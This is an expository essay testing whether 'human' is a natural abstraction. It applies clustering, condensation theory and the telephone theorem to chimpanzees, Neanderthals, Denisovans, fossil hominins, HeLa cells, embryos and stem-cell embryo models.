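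This dispute matters less for "human" than for "ape". Chimpanzees are more closely related to people than to gorillas, so the everyday category "ape", which excludes people, leaves out some descendants of the apes' common ancestor, just as "fish" leaves out some descendants of the first fish. Living humans are all one another's closest relatives and look and behave alike, so someone sorting by ancestry and someone sorting by appearance would usually draw the same boundary. Davis notes, in support of convergence, that Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish in the fourth century BCE, without any theory of evolution.

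### Defining humans by the properties of humans

Wentworth and Lorell dealt with the circularity of such a definition by clustering through repeated guesses. This can sort apes very quickly. Suppose a first guess puts six people and four chimpanzees in group A, and four people and six chimpanzees in group B. At every site with a fixed difference, 60% of group A and 40% of group B have the human version. Across millions of such sites, each person is therefore closer to the average of group A and each chimpanzee to the average of group B. The next round sorts them perfectly, without anyone needing to know beforehand what a human is.

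That example contains equal numbers of each species, which matters. The standard method, k-means, divides the data into a fixed number of clusters and minimizes the total squared distance from individuals to their cluster centres. Suppose we use one genome copy from each of 8 billion people and 300,000 chimpanzees, roughly the numbers alive, and count each difference as one unit of squared distance. With about 30 million fixed differences, a separate cluster for the chimpanzees reduces the total by about 9 × 10^12. Two people's copies differ at about 3 million places, so the average squared distance from a person to the human centre is half of that, or 1.5 million. If splitting people by ancestry removes 5% of this, it reduces the total by 75,000 × 8 billion, or 6 × 10^14.

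With two clusters, k-means would therefore split the people into two groups and put the chimpanzees in one of them. This is the hospital problem again, since a category that almost never varies explains little of the data. A method that repeatedly joins the nearest individuals avoids this problem, because any two people are within a few million differences of each other and tens of millions from any chimpanzee, so all the people join up before any of them joins a chimpanzee. Clustering removes the circularity, but a mind that sampled living apes in proportion to their numbers, and had room for only a few categories, might not start with "human".

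Clustering does not settle which features to use, which was the main concern of the reader who raised the objection. That reader preferred theories that start from basic facts. Thermodynamics, for example, started from the observation that heat can move things, and the concept of entropy came only later.

We can use apes to partly check whether any wide and typical selection of features gives the same clusters. If we sort people, chimpanzees and gorillas into two clusters, chimpanzees fall with people by DNA but with gorillas by body hair and gait. If we sort them into three, people form their own cluster with either set of features. The human cluster therefore depends less on the choice of features than the larger groups around it do.

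DNA also provides features that nobody has to choose with humans in mind. A machine can read random pieces of DNA from whatever is alive nearby without anyone first defining a face or a hand. This answers much of the complaint for "human" among living apes, though the observer still has to choose to sort whole organisms. It doesn't address the reader's other suggestion, that an abstraction matters mainly for what it allows someone to do, because a robust cluster can still be useless for a particular purpose.

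### Human, ape and mammal together

Another reader pointed out that a child who hears the word "dog" already has concepts for animals, heads and legs, and has only a few differences left to notice. A theory of concepts should therefore explain how concepts fit together. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, does this by allowing each latent variable to apply to only some of the observables.

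Abram Demski, who reviewed the theory that year, explains it with the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and clerks answer them from notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it is relevant to, and a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. Information shared by two answers should therefore go into one notebook with both tags, so that the clerk doesn't fetch it twice for a visitor who asks both questions.

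In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and their size is their entropy in bits. For a set of questions S, their total entropy cannot be lower than the joint entropy of the answers, H(X_S). Eisenstat calls a system of latent variables a perfect condensation if it reaches this minimum for every set of questions.

Suppose we describe two people, a chimpanzee and a dog, using 10 bits for each. All four descriptions share 5 bits about mammals. Those of the people and the chimpanzee share another 3 bits about apes, here including humans, and those of the two people share 1 more bit about humans. The remaining bits describe the individual. These sizes are invented to show how many bits each shared variable saves.

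| Question | Bits read with four separate descriptions | Bits read with "mammal", "ape" and "human" | Bits read without "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both people | 20 | 11 | 12 |
| One person and the chimpanzee | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| All four | 40 | 18 | 19 |

The system with all three variables reaches the minimum in every row. Without a variable for "human", the desk stores the human fact separately for each person. That wastes 1 bit when a visitor asks about both people, and would waste 999 bits for a question about 1,000 people. A mind therefore has a reason to form the category if it often has to think about many people at once, but not if it meets only one person.

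Filing a fact too narrowly also adds bits to some questions. If the ape facts were tagged only for the two people, the chimpanzee's notebook would need its own copy, and a question about one person and the chimpanzee would require 15 bits instead of 12. *elementary condensation* (2026) demonstrates the same effect with three words on a shared topic. When the topic is tagged for only two of the words, questions that combine one of those with the third require an extra bit.

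Eisenstat proved that if two minds' systems of latent variables are close enough to perfect, the variables must approximately correspond. *condensation and relevance* (2026) explains that the minds only have to agree that the questions exist, not on the answers. The agreement is cumulative, so two minds will match on everything about humans, including what humans share with apes and mammals, but may divide it differently among the human, ape and mammal levels. The theorem therefore supports a shared concept of what humans are like more directly than a shared concept of what sets them apart from other apes.

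Perfect condensation also requires that we can recover each shared variable from every observable it applies to. We cannot recover the species profile from one person, so each observable again has to be a large group. Some data have no good condensation, for example when two observables are independent until we learn a third. The theory also does not account for the amount of computation required, and it provides no method for finding the variables. *elementary condensation* used the score to compare ways of extracting concepts from small language models, but did not test whether two good systems agree.

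The variables can apply to overlapping groups, so they do not have to form a tree. "Female" applies to some people, some chimpanzees and some dogs, while "speaks French" applies to only some people. Each variable can have its own set of tags, so the facts that made the species profile fail mediation over local groups get their own variables, and "human" does not have to account for them.

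## Ancestors and extinct relatives

People and chimpanzees are easy to separate because the populations that once connected them have died out. Anyone who also classifies the dead has to decide how far back "human" goes. Wentworth's older criterion, information at a distance, applies to distance in time as well as space, so the observables here are successive generations. Perhaps 250,000 generations have passed since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated, which is a little over seven million years at 29 years per generation.

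### The telephone theorem

In the children's game of telephone, players whisper a message down a line and laugh at what comes out at the end. Wentworth, in *The Telephone Theorem* (2021), models the whole world as a game of this kind. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on be what each player passes on. Each player hears only the one before, so Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ. A step like this can lose information about M₀ but can't restore any:

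I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ I(M₀;M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information about the original message never rises and never goes below zero, so it must settle towards a limit. Once it is close to that limit, it can fall only slightly further, so each later step must pass on nearly all the information that remains. The limit may be zero, but if it isn't, something about the original message gets through every late step almost perfectly. In the game, this might be the length of the message, which players tend to preserve even when they mishear the words.

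Leon Lang wrote out an exact version for variables with finitely many values in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. A step from Mₙ to Mₙ₊₁ loses no information about M₀ if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

- fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1, and
- each function's value is as useful for predicting M₀ as the whole message it comes from.

The proof defines fₙ(Mₙ) as the best forecast of M₀ from Mₙ, which is the set of probabilities P(M₀|Mₙ). If a step loses no information, the messages before and after it must give the same forecast whenever they can occur together, and this forecast is the quantity that both preserve. Chan, Lang and Jenner later proved a version for the limit itself, in which the forecasts converge as the chain gets longer.

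At any finite step, the preserved quantity may be only approximately the same. In Wentworth's example, someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original, throws the original away, then cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds a random error with standard deviation σ, so no single piece stays accurate. But the average length of the pieces changes less with each round, because the errors partly cancel. Its expected squared error is σ²/2 + σ²/4 + σ²/8 + ..., which approaches σ², so after any number of rounds the average is at least as good as one direct measurement of the original. Similarly, a population can preserve information that no single line of descent within it does.

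Lang commented under Wentworth's essay that the mathematics seemed "pretty tautological" to him, though he still found it interesting. His deliberately uncharitable summary reduced the theorem to two claims. The first is that to predict M₀ from Mₙ, it is enough to keep the forecast of M₀ that Mₙ gives, which is true by definition. The second is that uncertainty about M₀ eventually stops growing. He also noted that the theorem does not identify the useful summaries, such as temperature or the length of a message. An appendix to the 2023 review, *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, illustrates why the theorem can't show that summaries are small with the example of a chain that perfectly copies everything, which satisfies the theorem but summarises nothing.

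Lang also objected that the theorem varies the sender of the information but keeps the receiver fixed. The receiver is M₀, the thing to be predicted, and the evidence about it comes from further and further away. Applied to descent, the theorem concerns what we can learn about one ancestral population from later and later descendants. Using "human" to predict what people's descendants will be like requires the reverse, a summary of the present population that works for many distant receivers. The theorem doesn't show that such a summary can leave anything out.

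### Mutation over 250,000 generations

*Differences between germline and somatic mutation rates in humans and mice* reports an average of 1.2 new mutations per 100 million bases in each human generation, from the genomes of parents and their children. *The germline mutational process in rhesus macaque* gives a consensus figure of 1.25, for parents with an average age of about 29. In a table of such estimates, *Human Germline Mutation and the Erratic Evolutionary Clock* lists 1.2 for chimpanzees as well. At this rate, the share of positions that never mutate in 250,000 generations is

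(1 − 1.2 × 10⁻⁸)^250,000 ≈ 0.997.

About 99.7% of the sequence survives. The table extends the calculation, assuming for simplicity that there is no selection and that each base is equally likely to change into any of the other three. Under these assumptions, each position starts with 2 bits of information, and unrelated sequences match at 25% of positions by chance.

| Generations | Years, at 29 per generation | Positions that match the original | Information left, out of 2 bits per position |
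|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 58,000 | 99.998% | 1.9996 |
| 25,000 | 725,000 | 99.97% | 1.996 |
| 250,000 | 7 million | 99.7% | 1.97 |
| 83 million | 2.4 billion | 45% | 0.13 |

Inheritance is far from the limit that the telephone theorem describes. Without selection that limit is zero, but the human line has lost only about 2% of the information over its whole history. Each generation copies DNA very accurately, but small losses over a few generations don't show that the sequence lasts forever. The theorem implies that losses per step are small near the limit, but it doesn't rule out small losses far from it. The theorem alone therefore can't settle whether "human" is what lasts.

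The 0.3% per line is probably too low. Two lines that each changed at 0.3% of positions would differ at 0.6%, about half the 1.23% that geneticists observe between people and chimpanzees. Part of the gap exists because the ancestral population already contained different versions of many sequences when it split. Generations may also have been shorter, or mutation faster, for some of the time. Even 500,000 generations would leave 99.4% of positions unchanged, so a higher figure wouldn't affect the conclusion.

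These figures follow each base back to whichever ancestor supplied it. Information about a particular ancestor disappears much sooner. Twenty generations back, a person's family tree has about a million places, and most of the people in them contributed no DNA to that person. The frequencies of common variants last longer. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, chance removes half of the genetic variation in about 14,000 generations, or 400,000 years. So after a few dozen generations most individual detail is gone, while the species profile has hardly changed. The appendix suggests looking for plateaus, stretches of the chain over which little more information is lost, because the interesting abstractions may be there rather than at infinity. The species profile looks like a good example, though it still loses information slowly.

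Fossils also carry information about ancestors to the present without passing it through later generations. DNA from a Neanderthal bone that lay in a cave for 50,000 years gives an observer evidence about ancestors that no living descendant carries.

### What selection conserves

Natural selection removes many of the mutations that damage an organism, so some sequences last much longer than the table suggests. This is hard to see over the human line alone, because a stretch of 200 bases has a 55% chance of surviving 250,000 generations without a mutation even if it does nothing (0.997^200 ≈ 0.55). Few unused stretches of that length would survive the much longer time that separates people from mice, so stretches that are identical in both species stand out.

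But the best-conserved sequences are poor evidence that an organism is human. They include genes for copying DNA, building proteins and releasing energy from sugar, and people share versions of these with mice and in many cases with yeast. The features that distinguish people from other apes are necessarily changes, and most are less than about seven million years old. If we took the limit literally and kept only what selection preserves over the longest times, the category left would be closer to "living thing" than to "human".

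Selection also preserves function more strictly than DNA sequence. Different triplets of bases can specify the same amino acid, so the DNA can change while the protein stays the same. An observer who compares working proteins will therefore find more conservation than one who compares bases, and the two will disagree somewhat about how similar distant ancestors are.

### No first human generation

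Every child belongs to the same population as its parents. In a population of 10,000 breeding individuals, a variant with a frequency of 50% typically moves by about 0.35 percentage points from one generation to the next. An estimate of that frequency from a random sample of 1,000 people is off by about 1.1 points, so an observer who sampled two successive generations this way usually couldn't tell which was which.

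The changes that distinguish people from other apes also arose at different times. For mutations that don't affect survival or reproduction, the number that spread to the whole population per generation equals, on average, the number that arise in one genome copy. At 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ mutations per base per generation and 3.1 billion bases, that is about 37. We could count an individual as human once it has, say, 90% of the changes, but no generation stands out from those just before and after it as the first human one.

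We can adapt the toy test to show how including the missing intermediates would change the result. Suppose an individual is equally likely to come from any time on the human line since the split from chimpanzees, and count it as human if it comes from the second half. Many sites changed from an old version to a new one during that time, and the observer doesn't know when each changed, so an individual a fifth of the way along has the new version at about a fifth of them. If only the two ends of the line existed, any one of these sites would be enough to tell whether an individual is human. With the whole line included, a single site leaves about 0.81 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty.

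A block of 1,000 such sites leaves only about 0.04 bits of uncertainty about membership, because it locates the individual to within a few percentage points of the line's length. Membership therefore passes the redundancy test, but a cutoff at 40% would pass just as well as one at 50%. Membership is also a poor mediator, since two such blocks still share about 3 bits of information about the individual's position along the line after we know it. That graded position is the better latent variable.

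The category "human" is sharp today because the populations that connected humans to chimpanzees through their common ancestor are extinct. If all of them were alive, repeatedly joining nearest neighbours would link humans to chimpanzees through a long series of close relatives.

The split between two lineages is one kind of natural boundary, and a biologist could define "human" as everything on our side of the split from chimpanzees. That would include *Australopithecus*, a group of small-brained apes that walked upright more than three million years ago and that few people call human. A later split would give a narrower category. But populations usually keep exchanging genes for some time after they begin to separate, so the splits are blurred too.

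### Neanderthals and Denisovans

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia until about 40,000 years ago. Denisovans lived further east, and geneticists identified them in 2010 from DNA in a Siberian finger bone. According to the dates Reich (2026) uses in *Hypothesis*, the ancestors of both groups separated from those of living people between 825,000 and 694,000 years ago, and from each other between 585,000 and 504,000 years ago.

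Neanderthals and Denisovans both had children with modern humans. People whose recent ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2% of their DNA from Neanderthals. Papuans also get a few per cent from Denisovans, and *A rarefaction approach to identify local introgression in a three population tree* (2026) describes the evidence for this as extensive. The early Eurasians in *A genome sequence from a modern human skull over 45,000 years old* had 2 to 3% Neanderthal ancestry. The skull belonged to a woman from Zlatý kůň in Czechia. She was human by every usual sign, but her population seems to have left no descendants among later Europeans or Asians, and no genetic information from it appears to have reached anyone alive.

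According to *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture*, relatives of hers at Ranis in Germany lived only about 80 generations after their ancestors mixed with Neanderthals. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (2026) looked for modern human DNA in ten Neanderthals who lived between about 50,000 and 40,000 years ago. If their ancestors had recently mixed with modern humans, each should have had several stretches of it longer than 1 centimorgan, a unit of genetic length that averages about a million bases. The longest candidate was 0.41 centimorgans. In those places, at least, children of mixed parentage seem to have left descendants among modern humans but not among the Neanderthals.

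DNA still separates living people from Neanderthals, but the pieces have to be much longer. When geneticists compared a high-quality Neanderthal genome with those of living people in 2014, they found only about 31,000 single-base changes that nearly everyone alive has and that Neanderthals and Denisovans lack, or one per 100,000 bases. For a 99% chance of including one, a piece has to be about 460,000 bases long, roughly a thousand times as long as for chimpanzees. Counting changes on the Neanderthal side as well would shorten it somewhat.

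Interbreeding adds another source of error. A short piece of DNA from someone with 2% Neanderthal ancestry has a 2% chance of having come from a Neanderthal, however accurately the observer reads it. The observer can solve this by sampling more pieces. With ten pieces from well-separated places in the genome, the chance that five or more came from Neanderthals is less than one in a million.

Neanderthals are a harder case than this suggests, because different parts of their biology have different histories. Most of their nuclear genome is closest to that of Denisovans, so a random nuclear gene would usually place them with Denisovans. But their mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to child, would place them with us, because it shares a more recent ancestor with that of living people, from between 495,000 and 387,000 years ago. The Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, shows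 the same pattern. Neanderthals also made stone tools by the Levallois technique, preparing a core before striking off a flake, as early modern humans did in Africa.

The usual explanation is that early relatives of modern humans mixed with the ancestors of Neanderthals between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago and contributed about 5% of the Neanderthal genome. Reich notes that, without selection, a type of mitochondrial DNA that starts at a frequency of 5% has only a 5% chance of replacing the rest. The same is true of a Y chromosome, so the chance of both is 0.25%. He proposes instead that a population from the modern human lineage expanded into Europe and absorbed so many locals that its descendants had about 95% local ancestry. On this view, it may be better to think of Neanderthals as a group that kept important modern human features while losing most of its original genes.

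In Reich's simulations on a grid of 400 small territories, expansion replaced most of the newcomers' genes across a wide range of settings. But it explained only one of the two exceptions. If group identity passed from father to son, the newcomers' Y chromosome survived, but their mitochondrial DNA was nearly always lost unless it gave its carriers an advantage of at least 5%. The proposal is therefore possible but needs an extra assumption. One study that Reich cites finds that all living people descend from two populations that began to separate about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago in a ratio of roughly 80 to 20. If that is right, our lineage cannot be traced back through a single population.

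### Fossils without genomes

Most extinct relatives have left no readable DNA, so anthropologists have to compare shapes and, increasingly, proteins. The large skull from Harbin in northeastern China, nicknamed Dragon Man, shows how a fossil's classification can change. In 2023, *"Dragon man" prompts rethinking of Middle Pleistocene hominin systematics in Asia* grouped Chinese fossils by shape and classified Harbin separately from the Denisovans. In 2025, Qiaomei Fu's team recovered proteins from the skull and mitochondrial DNA from the tartar on its tooth, and both matched Denisovans.

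Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible answer by a different method in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*. They predicted Denisovan anatomy from differences in gene regulation, then looked for skulls that fit. The most likely matches were the Harbin and Dali skulls from China and Kabwe 1 from Zambia. Kabwe 1 was found thousands of kilometres from any known Denisovan, so a match in shape can't establish descent without other evidence.

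Fossils from Xujiayao in northern China, which come from at least 16 individuals who lived between 199,000 and 138,000 years ago, now give a better picture of Denisovan anatomy. Du (2026), in *Chinese scientists confirm Xujiayao hominins as Denisovans, revealing shared physical traits*, reports that both proteins and shape identify the fossils as Denisovan, and lists traits such as a low, broad skull and thick bone. The protein evidence depends mainly on position 996 of one collagen chain, where Denisovans have the amino acid lysine and both Neanderthals and living people have arginine (*Xujiayao Denisovan Fossils*, 2026). In one bone, 57 protein fragments had lysine and one had arginine, so the reading is secure, but it is unclear how much a single position can prove about ancestry.

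A second protein gives a reason for caution. *Another rethink of Homo erectus and Denisovans with ancient proteins* (Hawks, 2026) discusses six teeth from about 400,000 years ago that anthropologists assign to *Homo erectus*, a species that arose much earlier and lived across a wider area. All six have two unusual variants in an enamel protein. One had not been seen before, but Denisovans also have the other, perhaps because the two groups interbred. The sample is also small, so a variant that only 60% of individuals carried would still appear in all six about 5% of the time.

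Hawks is equally cautious about ten more teeth from the Baxian and Naxian caves in Guangxi, in southern China. Their discoverers assigned them to *Homo erectus*, but the key comparisons included only one possible Denisovan tooth. Eight days after Hawks's article, Xinhua's *Fossils extend Denisovan range into subtropical south China, reveal unknown human lineage* (2026) reported on four teeth from two other caves in the region, two of them Denisovan. The other two, from Chuanshan Cave, are at least 101,000 years old, and their shape does not closely match that of any known group in East Asia. *Denisovans in Southern China and One Tooth That Won't Fit* (2026) explains that one of these two nevertheless has the protein variant first found in the *Homo erectus* teeth.

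Skull shape and DNA also give different dates. The Yunxian 2 skull, from central China, is about a million years old and badly crushed. After researchers reconstructed it digitally in 2025, they placed it on the Denisovan side and concluded that the split from modern humans was much earlier than others had thought (summarised in Meagher, 2026, *Scientists Reconstructed A 1 Million-Year-Old Skull. They Didn't Expect What Happened Next*). That puts the split more than a million years ago, well before Reich's range. Their family tree also placed Denisovans closer to modern humans than to Neanderthals, whereas nuclear DNA places them closer to Neanderthals. DNA is probably the better guide to the order of the branches, because it samples many thousands of separately inherited places in the genome, while a skull offers a few dozen measurements that tend to vary together.

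*Homo naledi*, from South Africa, has an even stranger mixture of features. It lived between 335,000 and 241,000 years ago, when early modern humans already existed elsewhere in Africa. Its wrists and feet look much like ours. However, *Heterochronies and allometries in the evolution of the hominid cranium* gives its brain volume as 465 to 560 cubic centimetres, well under half of ours, and finds that its skull proportions are close to those of much older species. Its discoverers say it buried its dead, but other researchers dispute this.

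Wits University's *Protein analysis of Homo naledi fossils finds zero male markers* (2026) describes tests on 23 teeth from at least 20 individuals. None of the teeth had the protein made by a gene on the Y chromosome. If half the population was male, the chance that 20 randomly chosen individuals would all be female is about one in a million. The research team suspects that only females were placed in the cave, but it acknowledges that the gene could have mutated or disappeared, as it has in some living men. Killgrove (2026), in *'A weird result from an already weird hominin'*, reported that experts were unsure what to make of the result. If the individuals were all female, the profile anthropologists have drawn of the species describes only its females.

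| Group | Evidence that places it near living people | Evidence that places it elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Neanderthals | Mitochondrial DNA, Y chromosome, Levallois tools | Most of the nuclear genome, skull shape |
| Denisovans, with Harbin and Xujiayao | Large brains, the family tree from the Yunxian study | Nuclear and mitochondrial DNA, Y chromosome, collagen |
| Chuanshan Cave teeth | None so far | One enamel protein variant, tooth shape |
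| *Homo naledi* | Wrists and feet | Brain size, skull proportions |

Nearly every kind of evidence distinguishes living people from chimpanzees in the same way. For ancestors and extinct relatives, whether a group counts as human can depend on which evidence an observer chooses, so membership fails strong redundancy once these groups are among the candidates. Everyday usage is also unsettled. Xinhua calls the unidentified Guangxi population a "human lineage", while Wits University calls *Homo naledi* a "non-human species".

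### Ghiselin, Hull, Boyd and Machery

Philosophers have argued about similar cases in terms of natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real structure in the world rather than human convention. Chan, Lang and Jenner compare the natural abstraction hypothesis to the view that natural kinds exist, though they think the hypothesis also covers artefacts such as cars, whose status as natural kinds philosophers dispute.

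The biologist Michael Ghiselin argued in *A Radical Solution to the Species Problem* (1974) that a species is an individual rather than a kind. It is a single thing with a beginning, an end and a location, and organisms are its parts. The philosopher David Hull developed the idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978). On this view, you are human because of your place in a network of descent, and no trait is necessary or sufficient. Hull held that if an animal identical to an extinct pterodactyl evolved from different ancestors, it would belong to a new species. He concluded that there is no human nature in the sense of a set of traits that makes someone human.

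On Ghiselin and Hull's view, descent makes someone human. This changes what the variable "human" means but doesn't necessarily make it harder to recover, because a face or a stretch of DNA can still be excellent evidence of descent. The exception would be a perfect copy with no human ancestors, since all its traits would wrongly indicate that it was human. Their view easily accommodates a missing leg or an unusual gene, but it has more trouble with the fossil record, because descent connects us to every ancestor and doesn't indicate where *Homo sapiens*, which they treat as an individual, began. Interbreeding makes that starting point even harder to locate, since some of our ancestors belonged to Neanderthal and Denisovan populations.

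Richard Boyd, another philosopher, kept the idea that species are kinds but dropped the requirement of a shared essence. In *Homeostasis, Species, and Higher Taxa* (1999) and earlier work, he described them as clusters of properties that some mechanism tends to keep together. For a species, the mechanisms include interbreeding, common descent and shared ways of developing from an embryo. An organism can lack any one of the properties and still belong to the species, and borderline cases may have no correct answer.

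Boyd's account also concerns membership, but it explains why there is a species profile to find. It is the closest of the three to a natural latent, since both start from the observation that traits come in bundles, but Boyd requires neither strong redundancy nor mediation. Critics have objected that species also contain stable differences, such as those between males and females or between caterpillars and butterflies, which a single cluster describes badly. The toy test had the same problem when the juveniles caused membership to fail mediation. Boyd's tolerance of borderline cases seems an advantage in classifying Neanderthals, because their mitochondrial and nuclear DNA conflict.

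In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Edouard Machery defended human nature against Hull by defining it more modestly, as the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs qualifies, even though some people can't walk. The belief that water is wet is also common, but it doesn't qualify because people learn it. A person can lack any one of these properties and still be human, so Machery's view is compatible with Hull's account of membership.

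He describes the species profile and takes membership as given. But his human nature covers only part of the profile that an alien would find by comparing random groups, because that profile also includes languages and laws. To separate human nature from the rest, the alien would need to know why people have each trait as well as how common it is. His definition also sets no threshold for how common a trait must be. For example, most adults worldwide lose much of their ability to digest milk sugar, but most adults of northern European descent keep it because of mutations that spread within the last 10,000 years. Whether that ability belongs to human nature depends on the threshold and on when someone takes the sample.

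## Embryos, cell lines and other cases where the signs disagree

Extinct relatives are hard to classify because they fall between living people and other apes. A few things alive today, such as a dish of cancer cells or a five-day-old embryo, are hard to classify because their DNA is human but other signs of membership are missing or point to a different answer. For the 8 billion people now alive, genome, anatomy, development, descent and behaviour nearly always lead to the same answer, as strong redundancy requires.

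### HeLa cells

In February 1951, doctors in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical cancer and put them in a culture dish. She died that October, but the cells kept doubling about once a day, and laboratories around the world still grow them under the name HeLa. According to Discover's *No Longer Human*, a single stray cell could take over another dish within a month, and some researchers who thought they were studying liver cells were studying HeLa cells.

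An observer who sequences HeLa DNA will identify it as human. The cells have many mutations and rearrangements, but a 430-base piece still distinguishes them from a chimpanzee about as well as a piece from Lacks's blood would have. HeLa cells typically have between 76 and 80 chromosomes, while people usually have 46 and chimpanzees 48. Chromosome count is an imperfect test of whether something is human anyway, because people with Down syndrome have 47.

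HeLa cells are much more like microbes than like people in anatomy and behaviour. In 1991 the evolutionary biologists Leigh Van Valen and Virginia Maiorana proposed classifying them as a new species, *Helacyton gartleri*, named partly after Stanley Gartler, the geneticist who first documented their success. They argued that HeLa cells occupy a different niche from people, do not mate with them and evolve separately. In the same issue of *Evolutionary Theory*, a journal that Van Valen edited, the marine biologist Richard Strathmann argued that many other cancer cell lines had also changed from parts of an animal into single-celled organisms.

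Some biologists objected that survival in a dish is artificial and has little to do with evolution in nature. Van Valen replied that modern maize can't survive without people either. A contagious tumour of dogs also supports his side, because it survives without any laboratory. Its cells descend from one dog that lived thousands of years ago, and they pass from animal to animal, mostly during mating.

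The new species would be harder to place in a larger group. Van Valen thought that HeLa was not a primate in the usual sense, but that calling it a protist (a member of the group that includes amoebas and algae) would mean the same group had evolved twice. Strathmann accepted that this had happened many times. His view would make many laboratory cell lines candidates for new species. Taxonomists have not adopted the species name proposed for HeLa.

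HeLa cells descend from a human, but that doesn't settle whether they are human, because a lineage can leave a category by changing enough. People, for example, descend from apes that were not human. Laboratories treat HeLa as human material. The International Society for Stem Cell Research publishes guidelines that scientists in many countries follow, and the section on laboratory work, *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025), covers HeLa under its rules for human cells and tissues. "Human" is an adjective there and refers to where the cells came from. Whether something is a human cell and whether it is a human are different variables, and HeLa cells are usually considered human cells but not humans.

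### Embryos and molar pregnancies

A newly fertilised human egg has a human genome and human parents, but no organs, nerves or behaviour. Few people doubt that this cell is human, but people disagree about whether it is *a* human. For about two weeks the embryo can still split into identical twins, so even the number of individuals is not settled.

The primitive streak, a groove that marks the main axis of the future body, appears at around 14 days. Many countries forbid researchers to grow human embryos beyond this point. *Human stem cell-based embryo models* (Martinez Arias, Rivron and colleagues, 2026) traces the limit to a US government proposal of 1979 and a British committee of 1984. ISSCR's current guidance permits culture, after specialist review, until day 14 or the appearance of the streak, whichever comes first. It also allows for longer culture where the law permits it and the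 public broadly supports it.

At this early stage, development is a poor sign of membership in the category "human". According to Martinez Arias and colleagues, only about a third of fertilised eggs progress beyond the third week. Without further tests, the uncertainty about whether a particular egg will do so is about 0.92 bits, close to the 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

Legal definitions of an embryo rely on different signs. *Re-defining the human embryo* (De Miguel Beriain, Rueda and Villalba, 2024) distinguishes definitions by origin, usually fertilisation, from definitions by potential. Dutch law uses potential and counts any cell or group of cells that can grow into a human as an embryo. A 1996 US funding law uses origin and includes organisms derived from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells by cloning or "any other means". The European Union's highest court ruled in 2011 that an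 unfertilised egg stimulated to divide was a human embryo because it could begin to develop as one, but later ruled that such an egg counts only if it has the inherent capacity to develop into a human being.

De Miguel Beriain and colleagues want to apply that test to fertilised eggs too. They propose that a fertilised egg is not an embryo if it could never lead to a birth, even in a healthy uterus.

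A molar pregnancy shows how much depends on the choice. About 1 in 600 UK pregnancies is molar, according to *Gestational trophoblastic disease*. In a complete mole, all the nuclear DNA comes from the father, usually because one sperm fertilised an egg that had no chromosomes and the sperm's set then doubled. The result is abnormal placental tissue with no fetal parts. A partial mole has three sets of chromosomes, two of them from the father.

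*Hydatidiform Mole* reports that a complete mole has a normal number of chromosomes, and that 90% have the 46,XX pattern of an ordinary female, so counting chromosomes will not reveal one. A short piece of its DNA also looks like anyone's. If the mole came from a single doubled sperm, it can be recognised because its two copies of each chromosome are identical, whereas in most people they differ at roughly one base in a thousand. If those differences were evenly spread, an observer would have to compare both copies over about 4,600 bases to have a 99% chance of finding one in an ordinary person. Showing that something is badly wrong with the tissue therefore takes ten times as many bases as showing that it is human, which takes only a few hundred.

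Taken literally, a definition of "human embryo" based on fertilisation includes a complete mole, while one based on the potential to become a child excludes it. In rare cases a mole grows beside a normal twin, which has the same father but, unlike the mole, can become a child. *Twin pregnancy with incomplete hydatidiform mole and coexistent normal live fetus* gives a frequency of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 pregnancies for complete moles.

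### Embryo models

Researchers can also grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm. One kind, the blastoid, is a hollow ball with a knot of cells inside, much like a human embryo five days after fertilisation. According to NexoScience's *Human blastoid models* (2026), Hani Jieun Kim, Pengyi Yang and colleagues compared gene activity in four versions of the blastoid with a map of more than 14,000 cells from real embryos. None matched completely. Two produced all three of the embryo's main cell types. In the other two, large shares of the cells resembled nothing in a real embryo, and one version lacked a whole cell type. A blastoid can therefore have the shape of an embryo without matching its gene activity.

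The ISSCR used to divide stem cell-based embryo models into "integrated" ones, which had all the tissues needed to support an embryo, and "non-integrated" ones, which got lighter review. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain why their working group recommended dropping the division. Some models without the cells that form the placenta had still developed organised, embryo-like structures, so the presence of those cells did not reliably predict how far a model could develop. Since August 2025, the guidelines have required specialist review and a time limit agreed in advance for every three-dimensional, spatially organised human embryo model. They forbid transferring a model to a uterus or growing it towards viability in an artificial womb. Clark and colleagues maintain that no current model is biologically equivalent to an embryo, but Australian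 law treats some models as embryos.

The new rule still needs a boundary. Lewis and Holm (2026) point out in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* that the rule clearly includes a blastoid and clearly excludes a ball of placental cells. The difficult cases are partial models, such as gastruloids, which form a head-to-tail axis but lack the tissues that would support an embryo. Lewis and Holm would include any three-dimensional structure that contains derivatives of pluripotent stem cells (cells able to form every tissue of the body) and is designed to reproduce the organisation or milestones of an embryo, even if it could not develop for long.

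A definition by potential is hard to apply here because the guidelines prohibit the decisive test, which is to transfer a human model to a uterus and see whether a baby develops. Others have proposed testing pig or monkey models instead, but Lewis and Holm reply that implantation and early development differ too much between species for the result to be decisive. Comparison with real embryos is also limited. *The ethics of human-embryoids model* notes that researchers build the models partly to avoid experiments on human embryos, but would need more of those experiments to check the models. So the variable on which Dutch law depends may be impossible to infer from permitted observations.

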